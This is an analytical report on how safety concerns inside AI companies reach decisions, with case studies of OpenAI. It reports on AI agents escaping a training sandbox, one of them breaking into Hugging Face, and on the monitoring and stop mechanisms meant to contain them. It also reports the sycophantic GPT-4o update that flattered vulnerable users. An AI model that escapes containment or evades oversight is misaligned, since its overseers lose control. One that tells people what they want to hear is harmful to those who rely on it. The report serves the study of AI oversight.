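# Whether internal escalation and audit trails change what organisations decide about AI systems

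## How a concern reaches a decision, and how its effect can be tested

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether to launch a system, keep testing it, change its rules or withdraw it. The people who work closest to a system, and the software that monitors it, often detect a problem before the person making that decision does. Internal escalation means bringing such a concern to someone who can act on it. Large AI developers have formal channels for this, such as reporting lines, hotlines and review committees, and they keep logs of what their systems did and what staff decided. Banks and hospitals had similar reviews for financial models and medical research well before, and some recent laws require AI developers to keep channels and records.

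A company can have a hotline, a committee and a full set of logs and still launch every product on schedule. To test whether these measures change decisions, one has to trace a concern from the person who first had it to the outcome, then ask what the organisation would have done if nobody had spoken up.

### The five steps

An escalation path is the route a concern takes to a decision-maker, the person or body with the authority to launch, delay, stop or change the system. Someone has to notice the problem, record it and pass it up. The decision-maker then has to decide, and staff have to carry out the decision. If the concern is lost at any of these steps, the system stays as it was, and an outsider who sees only the unchanged system cannot tell where the concern was lost.

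People miss a problem when nobody is looking for it, or when they mistake its signs for an ordinary fault. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox (a computing environment closed off from the internet) and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the escaped model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

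A failure to record a concern is harder to notice. An engineer may raise a doubt in a meeting, but nobody enters it in the incident log, which lists failures, alerts and near misses with the response to each. The next person to see the same sign has no earlier record to work from. Months later, nobody can show that the engineer gave a warning, and others at the meeting may remember it differently.

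Each person who passes a concern up the organisation also summarises it, and may soften it. Some people hold concerns back for fear of retaliation, and others misclassify them. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, a possible incident may be identified through automated monitoring, "employee escalation", user feedback, regulators or the press. Staff then assess whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. These staff have real power, because a concern they judge minor goes no further. OpenAI's responders made a similar judgement about an alert on 27 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, when they advised that stopping the test was not required.

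A decision-maker can hear a concern in full and rightly reject it, because many concerns are mistaken and some are correct but weigh less than the reasons for going ahead. The step fails when the concern arrives after the launch or without its supporting evidence, or when the decision-maker puts off answering until the system has launched. One remedy is a threshold, a criterion set in advance that triggers an action once it is met. Thresholds leave less to argue about when the decision is made, though somebody still has to judge whether the system has met the criterion.

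Even a clear decision to stop an AI system may have no effect if the shutdown mechanism fails. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 involving an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. The agent found a gap in the network filtering of its training sandbox and used it to question a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first question got through, and it took another three minutes for an employee to acknowledge the alert. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically at this point, but it did not. Staff had to shut it down manually, about two and a half hours after the alert.

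OpenAI had announced new monitoring only a month earlier. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a rule under which a flag pages an on-call team, and the run stops if staff cannot clear the flag within 30 minutes. Stopping is therefore the default, and staff need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. This helps when staff are undecided or do not answer the page, but it depends on a stop mechanism that works. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system built to stop models, which now halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds do not include the time an alert waits to be read, or the time a responder spends looking for someone with the authority to act.

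### The usual machinery

Staff ordinarily raise a concern with their line manager, who understands the work but is often also responsible for meeting the launch date. On-call responders, engineers who take turns answering alerts at any hour, act within minutes and can often shut down a faulty service on their own judgement. They are poorly placed to handle slower questions, such as whether a chatbot is suitable for teenagers, which set off no alarm and have no single fault to fix.

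Hotlines exist for employees who do not trust the ordinary channel. In January, OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy, which lists managers, human resources, Compliance and Legal as existing routes, alongside an anonymous 24-hour Integrity Line opened in April 2024. The policy covers AI safety as well as breaches of law or company rules, and it prohibits retaliation. Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of potential violations, and the company may share certain issues with the Audit Committee of its board. None of these teams decides on launches at OpenAI, so a concern about a launch must still reach the people who do after the hotline receives it.

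Launch-review committees are closer to the decision. They carry out governance reviews, which are formal assessments of an AI system before or after an organisation puts it to use. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 practitioners from companies, government, universities and nonprofits, eight of whom described such a board. Some boards reviewed every model, some read only the documentation, and some looked at a system when its developers asked, which lets the developers decide what the board sees.

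A safety advisory group is a specialised committee of this sort for the most severe risks. Above it, a board committee oversees the executives, but it meets less often and knows mainly what they tell it. Internal audit comes last. In the "three lines of defense" arrangement familiar from banking, business units manage their own risks, a separate risk department checks them, and internal auditors examine whether both followed the rules. Auditors usually arrive after the event, so they seldom stop a launch, though they may change how the organisation handles the next one.

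### Advice and stop authority

A body has stop authority if it has the recognised right to halt a launch, test or system without first getting someone else's approval. Many review bodies lack this authority, and their names don't show which ones have it. Of the eight boards in the interviews by Hadley and colleagues, three had no power to make decisions (one in government, one in a technology company and one in health care). The other five could make decisions by majority, unanimity, consensus or a ruling from their co-chairs.

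The distinction between advising and deciding matters a lot when the adviser and the decision-maker disagree, which is also when a concern could do most to change the decision. It matters less if the decision-maker always follows the advice.

OpenAI has both kinds of body. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers model capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has a "High" threshold, which requires sufficient safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which requires them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level when it wrote the document, and committed to halting further development until it had.

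The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, applies these thresholds. It receives a report on a model's capabilities and, where needed, another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, receives the recommendation, makes all final decisions and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot hold up a launch by withholding its opinion. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

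The body is therefore advisory, and its members are appointed by the person they advise. It does decide some questions itself, including whether the framework covers an ambiguous case. It also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Leadership can less easily dismiss a finding that a model has done so than a general expression of unease, because the company has already published what is supposed to happen next.

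The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees OpenAI's leadership. In 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders were to brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

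The committee's powers grew when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments in return for letting the restructuring proceed, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the deal, has tracked them. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and it formally has the power to require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The campaigners doubt that it can make full use of this power, because its members are part-time, there is no public evidence that it has its own staff, and everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. Some of this doubt rests on a lack of public information, since OpenAI has published neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor an account of the support it receives.

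The structure may change. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The status of the staff who do the underlying work is also disputed. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and that OpenAI replied that the team remains.

### What an audit trail can prove

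An audit trail consists of records made at the time that let a later reader reconstruct what a system did and what people decided about it. It may include system logs, tickets, messages, test reports and minutes. From a good one, a reader can also establish who knew of a problem and when. In the times from 20 September, for example, OpenAI could no longer be described as unaware once a staff member had acknowledged the alert, so the remaining delay of nearly two and a half hours was in responding.

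An acknowledgement time proves that somebody responded to an alert, but not that they understood it. Outsiders also know the sequence only from the incident report that OpenAI released five days later. That report is a post-mortem, an organisation's own account of an incident, its causes and the changes made. A post-mortem is weaker evidence than the logs it is based on, because the people who write it know how the incident ended and have an interest in how the account reads.

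It is harder to establish why a decision was made than when. OpenAI commits in the *Preparedness Framework* to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The second commitment is more useful to a later investigator, who can check whether those conditions occurred and whether anyone reopened the decision. However, people record only the reasons they are willing to put on file. Minutes may accurately cite satisfactory test results but omit that a competitor was due to launch the following week.

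Logs do not record what would have happened if nobody had raised a concern. If a company delays a launch after a warning, the audit trail contains the warning and the delay, but it does not show whether the company would have delayed anyway because the servers were not ready. The counterfactual effect of the concern is the difference between what the organisation decided and what it would have decided without the concern.

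### Why the visible cases mislead

Outsiders learn of failed escalation through leaks, lawsuits and accidents. Successful escalation leaves little public evidence, because a launch delayed by three weeks to fix a fault gives outsiders no reason to investigate. Public cases therefore heavily over-represent ignored warnings that ended badly.

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described delays that the public might not have known about without the trial. In May 2026 he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee's requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain treat this as encouraging, but point out that details of when and why the committee used its powers are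 missing.

The evidence can be biased in the other direction too, since organisations choose which successes to describe. They also choose how to count them. Among the eight review boards that Hadley and colleagues documented, one measured its success by the number of approvals and of issues caught before deployment, one by registered tools and completed reviews, one by overdue findings, and one by a "lack of public failures". The other four had no measure yet or specified none. The number of issues caught before deployment comes closest to measuring a board's effect, but a development team might have caught some of them anyway. A lack of public failures could reflect an excellent board, luck, or failures that nobody has discovered.

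Academic research fills less of the gap than its volume suggests. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of practitioners. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good for learning how people experience a review process and where they think it fails, but they are a weak way of learning what a company would have launched without it, because the person answering usually does not know.

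An invented example shows how far apart the possible measurements can lie. Suppose employees of a company raise 100 concerns in a year, and a change of the kind they asked for follows in 40 cases. The company reports that it acted on 40 per cent. An investigator then compares the dates and finds that in 25 of the 40 cases the responsible team had already scheduled the change before anyone raised the concern. If all 25 would have gone ahead regardless, the calculation is

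40 − 25 = 15 changes, or 15 per cent of the 100 concerns.

Suppose that six of the 60 concerns that were not followed by a change turn into accidents or lawsuits, and a newspaper reports all six. Its readers see six ignored warnings and conclude that raising concerns at this company is useless. The company's report and the newspaper's list are both accurate, but neither measures whether raising concerns changed the company's decisions. A company where concerns never changed anything could publish the same figure of 40 per cent if it had planned all 40 changes before the concerns were raised, and it could have the same six scandals.

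The figure of 15 is not exact either. Teams often drop planned work, and if five of the 25 scheduled changes would have been dropped but for the concern, the effect rises to 20. If a regulator had demanded six of the remaining 15 changes in the same month, it may be as low as nine. A concern may also bring a planned change forward by half a year, which matters if people are being harmed in the meantime. A simple count misses this, and it also treats a reworded warning label and a cancelled launch as equal. To tell the 25 planned changes from the other 15, the investigator needs a dated record of the plan as it stood before the concern arrived.

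### The tests for a single case

A single case has no comparison group, and companies are unlikely to ignore a random half of their safety warnings to measure the effect. Researchers therefore have to read each case closely for signs that the concern changed the decision.

Showing that a concern changed a decision requires a record written before the launch or the harm, such as an email, a ticket or minutes. Recollections gathered afterwards are weaker evidence, because people remember their doubts more clearly once events have proved them right. The organisation's plan must also have changed after the concern was raised. For example, it may have delayed a launch, ended a test, changed a rule or withdrawn a system. Holding a meeting about the concern or setting up a committee does not count. Finally, there must be no better explanation for the change, since press coverage, a regulator's letter,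 a lawsuit, a technical delay or a rival's product can change a decision in the same week as an internal warning.

The two delays Kolter described only partly pass the test. He says decisions changed, but the evidence is testimony given later. Without knowing which models were delayed, when or why, outsiders can't rule out that the releases would have been late anyway.

The September incident is stronger evidence that an alert changed a decision, at least the narrow decision to stop the run. Staff ended the run by hand after the alert, and it is hard to think of another reason for them to have done so. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI also abandoned training of that model and paused work on its most capable ones, for the second time in less than three months. The company said it would resume only after confirming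 that the gap was closed and carrying out further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The cause of the pause is less certain, because it followed the Hugging Face breach as well as the alert, and it came in a month when California's governor had ordered officials to advance a "kill switch" for advanced models and a shutdown bill was before the US Senate.

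## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against user data

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, despite doubts among its own expert testers. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's post-mortem of 2 May, described the evidence OpenAI had before the launch and called the decision to launch wrong. The testers could not block the update themselves, but the people who could heard their concern and weighed it before going ahead.

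### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

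OpenAI then reviewed the update in several ways. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused on users trying to do harm and on some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

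Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gave a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*. In A/B tests of many candidate versions, users preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the product team. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH "off", too eager to keep the conversation going and extravagant in its praise of users.

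The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers called it sycophancy among themselves and the decision-makers heard only that the tone was odd. The dated messages in that channel would probably settle the question, but they are not public.

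Tone and sycophancy are also hard to separate. *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites work in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic and less accurate. A tester who complained about the tone may therefore have been reacting to sycophancy.

An earlier sign had come from outside the company in March, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few deputies and asked them to investigate. There is no public evidence that anyone raised these emails in discussions of the April update.

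### Why the numbers won

An A/B result gives the direction and size of an effect, and a manager can show it to a colleague who was not there. A tester who says that a model feels slightly off has not said how serious the fault is, how often it occurs or what would fix it. The person who wants to delay a launch usually has to justify the delay, which is hard to do with only a feeling. OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers".

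The A/B tests measured whether users liked the model, which OpenAI had just trained partly on whether users liked its answers. An improved model and a merely more flattering one would both have scored well, so the result, though precise, gave OpenAI little evidence of which it had built.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the decision-makers had put the chance of a serious sycophancy problem at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a flattering model does well in A/B tests 90 per cent of the time and a sound one 80 per cent. A good result then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the chance of a problem barely moves, to about 11 per cent. Suppose also that testers express doubts about 60 per cent of flattering models and 20 per cent of sound ones, whatever the A/B tests show. Their doubts multiply the odds by three:

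1/9 × 1.125 × 3 = 0.375, which is a probability of about 27 per cent.

On these assumptions, the vague remark is much stronger evidence than the measurement. If the same testers also had doubts about 60 per cent of sound models, their doubts would be no evidence of a problem. The weight their doubts deserve therefore depends on their record, and OpenAI has not published how often they had doubts about earlier updates or how often they were right. A company could establish that record by logging each doubt before a launch and checking afterwards whether it was right.

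OpenAI's decision to release the update despite testers' doubts can reasonably be defended. By the company's account, the testers expressed only mild doubts and did not identify the fault. Few updates would be released if every unexplained doubt stopped a launch. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it could reverse the release within days, as it later did.

The case against is stronger, because sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured convincing sycophantic answers over accurate ones. It also lists sycophancy test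 sets that anyone could download. OpenAI was adding user ratings to its training, so it had good reason to run one of them.

OpenAI also describes the vibe checks as a way to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so good results on those tests were a poor reason to set the testers' doubts aside. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who otherwise praised the post-mortem, thought that dismissing the doubts was the biggest mistake in the affair. It would have been hard to justify cancelling the update because of the doubts alone, but easy to justify delaying it for a sycophancy test. OpenAI leaves out this option when it presents the decision as a choice between launching and withholding. The escalation path worked in this case, but the decision-makers had too narrow an idea of what counted as evidence.

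### The withdrawal

The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day, and complaints followed almost at once. Georgetown Law recounts that when one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million in its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

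By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company says it was watching both user feedback and internal signals, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly it would have acted without the public ridicule. OpenAI knew of the testers' doubts before the launch, but as far as outsiders can tell, those doubts did not delay it.

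The rollback also only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding that it wanted to keep.

### Who objected and who decided

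OpenAI has admitted that testers had doubts, that it had no launch test for sycophancy and that releasing the update was "the wrong call". It has not said who made that call, and its post-mortem uses "we" throughout. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the Model Behavior team as the source of the objection. They report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but do not say whether he or someone else gave the final approval despite the objection. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed who authorised the release as an open question.

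Seven lawsuits go further than these admissions. Two legal groups filed them in California on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese register of AI incidents, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. The allegation concerns the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024, so proving it would not show what the decision-makers knew about HH eleven months later.

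The same caution applies to the suit that the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, filed in August 2025. He began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the April update, and took his own life in April. These cases may still bring out records that OpenAI has not volunteered. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) describes the Raine suit as the one that takes chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026, demanding records on sycophancy among other subjects.

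### Whether the promised changes lasted

In the post-mortem, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was indirect measurements or expert judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

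OpenAI later introduced tests for sycophancy and reported the results in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report it published with the model in August 2025. Staff scored responses in conversations resembling real use, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its successor, the main GPT-5 model, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

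OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5, so measuring sycophancy changed the model as well as the review. The offline improvement is harder to interpret as a result, because a model can learn to score well while remaining partly sycophantic. The A/B figures are more persuasive because they come from real conversations, though OpenAI called them preliminary.

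Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how users who had grown attached to GPT-4o later protested when GPT-5 replaced it, and how Altman agreed within days to bring it back. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. In its notice of the change, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Like the April update, this was a small change of personality, but this time the company had checked for sycophancy before release.

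Commercial pressure did not ease. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees and wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of a 5 per cent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

Later system cards report tests for related problems instead. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. By November, OpenAI had added tests for mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) to its standard review before launch. These tests cover some of the worst effects of sycophancy, such as encouraging a delusion, but would not necessarily detect a chatbot that praises a bad business plan. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and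 GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) nor its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) contains a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still calculate one, but outsiders can no longer compare it across models.

No public example has emerged of OpenAI delaying or withholding a model because it was sycophantic, though the two unnamed delays in Kolter's testimony could include one. The company released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational, after the model scored worse than its predecessor on both of the new tests. The mental health score fell from 0.944 to 0.883 and the emotional reliance score from 0.986 to 0.945, where 1 would mean no unsafe responses. Both were still well above the August version's scores. OpenAI said it would investigate further after the launch.

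A closer parallel to April 2025 came in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test that uses long simulated conversations. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI launched the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

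This decision was better informed than the one in April 2025. The experiments with users counted harmful responses rather than approval, and OpenAI had deliberately made the simulated conversations difficult. But OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that the results of A/B tests have wide margins of error, because the tests are small and such responses are very rare. Such a test can easily miss a real increase in harmful responses. As in April, OpenAI launched after getting a warning from one kind of test and reassuring results from tests with users.

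OpenAI has since introduced tests that can hold a model back, though for a different kind of behaviour. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), after the Hugging Face breach the company set up "blocking alignment evaluations", which a model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. These were part of its response to the risk that a model could carry out cyberattacks.

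## The Tumbler Ridge account: staff who wanted to call the police

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's software flagged the account for human review. About a dozen employees discussed the posts and disagreed about what to do, and some urged senior management to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal* report that broke the story. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

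On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five children, wounded about 25 other people and killed herself.

The testers of GPT-4o could only say that the model felt off, whereas the employees in June 2025 could read the conversations and asked for a specific action, a report to the police. Their concern got through the first three of the five steps from noticing a problem to carrying out a decision. It failed at the fourth, when someone at OpenAI decided against a report.

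### The threshold and who applied it

OpenAI said afterwards that it would have reported the account only if it had found a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A risk is credible if the person seems to intend the harm and be capable of it, and imminent if the harm is about to happen. Staff seem to have looked for something more specific. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) describes a later letter in which Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, told Canadian ministers that a user no longer had to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence before OpenAI would consider a referral. Under the earlier practice, then, someone who described shootings without naming a place or a date could fall short of the threshold, however worried the reviewers were.

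The employees who wanted to call the police seem to have been applying the rule, not asking for an exception to it. According to The Next Web, they saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is close to the rule's wording. They apparently thought the account met the threshold, and whoever rejected their advice thought it did not.

The attack came eight months later. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, the people who applied the rule strictly may have read it correctly. The fault would then lie in the rule, which did not cover a credible danger with no known date, and a more careful reading of it might have led to the same decision.

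Accounts differ on who decided against contacting the police. The Decoder reports that management did, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that company leaders did after staff had urged an alert. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, wrote that the dozen staff debated the question and "ultimately decided not to". All three were summarising the same *Journal* article, so the difference probably comes from loose paraphrasing, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's wording is weak evidence that the staff made the decision themselves.

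OpenAI's own statements cast more serious doubt on the claim that leaders overruled staff. The company confirmed in February that staff had considered a referral and decided that the interactions did not warrant one, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). In a letter to Canadian officials on 26 February, it said that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Neither statement mentions leaders overruling anyone, but this doesn't rule it out, since a company can attribute to its reviewers a conclusion that only some of them shared.

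It is also unclear whether the reviewers needed permission to contact the police. The Decoder reports that human reviewers can do so themselves when they see an immediate risk of serious physical harm. If that was true in June 2025, the employees who appealed to senior management may have done so because their colleagues disagreed with them, or because reviewers needed approval in practice despite their formal authority.

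### What the lawsuits allege

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), these later complaints added the allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. The company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships, then allegedly overruled the recommendation.

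One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, or someone under him made the decision, and it says that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show from direct knowledge. The complaints also allege that if anyone considered the risk of deaths at all, OpenAI treated it as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026).

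OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself, and that political and public relations considerations played no part. EconoTimes reports that, in a motion filed in early December, OpenAI also denied that Altman was involved or that the company had been protecting its valuation, its image or a future share offering.

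These replies identify only people who did not make the decision. The reporting lines Kwon describes suggest that the decision-maker worked in Kwon's part of the company, but they don't show how senior that person was.

British Columbia's own suit, filed on 21 September, also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province bases this allegation on the whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*. The suit therefore does not independently confirm the newspaper's evidence.

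In an amended complaint of 8 December, Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant killed at the school, alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice. If he is right, someone raised the matter again after the first refusal, and the company probably has dated messages from both occasions.

Of these allegations, the one about motive has the least public evidence behind it. An executive worried about publicity and an executive who read "imminent" strictly would both have refused to call the police, and in either case outsiders would have seen only that the company banned the account and said nothing. They could tell which reason applied only from a record of the reasons given at the time.

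### Which records could settle it

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In October the company went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce certain documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

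It has had less success in California. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes a 3 December order in which federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal on the conversations in the complaints and briefs. The defendants had cited the police investigation, a US law on stored communications and Canadian privacy law. The judge found these grounds insufficient and noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy. She allowed redactions only of practical guidance on making weapons and references to third parties. The parties still had to argue over the complete logs.

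The conversations will help outsiders judge whether a sensible reviewer should have seen a credible danger in June 2025, but they cannot show who rejected the recommendation or why. That information would be in OpenAI's tickets, messages and minutes, which the plaintiffs may obtain if their cases survive the motion to dismiss. The court has scheduled a hearing on the motion for 11 February 2027.

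### The case for caution

OpenAI argues in its motion that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The comparison partly favours the company, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask further questions, while OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. According to the company, more than 10,000 of Van Rootselaar's messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff.

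Reporting users to the police also has drawbacks. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some would stop if they expected a company to pass their words to the police. They would then miss any advice to seek help. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson, the law firm acting for the victims, relays OpenAI's point that referring users too often could distress a young person when officers arrive unannounced.

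Scale makes these costs much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users and that 50 of them are planning an attack. The company's software flags 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only one harmless user in 10,000. This is a very accurate flag, yet it produces

50 × 0.9 = 45 correct flags and about 500,000,000 × 0.0001 = 50,000 false ones.

Fewer than one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous, so if the company reported every flagged user to the police, officers would visit more than 1,000 harmless people for each would-be attacker.

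Suppose employees read every flagged conversation. Under a strict standard, they refer 36 of the 45 planners and 1 per cent of the harmless users. A looser standard raises those figures to 40 planners and 3 per cent.

| Whom the company reports (invented numbers) | Planning an attack | Harmless | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software flags | 45 | 50,000 | 0.09% |
| Users referred under a strict standard | 36 | 500 | 6.7% |
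| Users referred under a looser standard | 40 | 1,500 | 2.6% |

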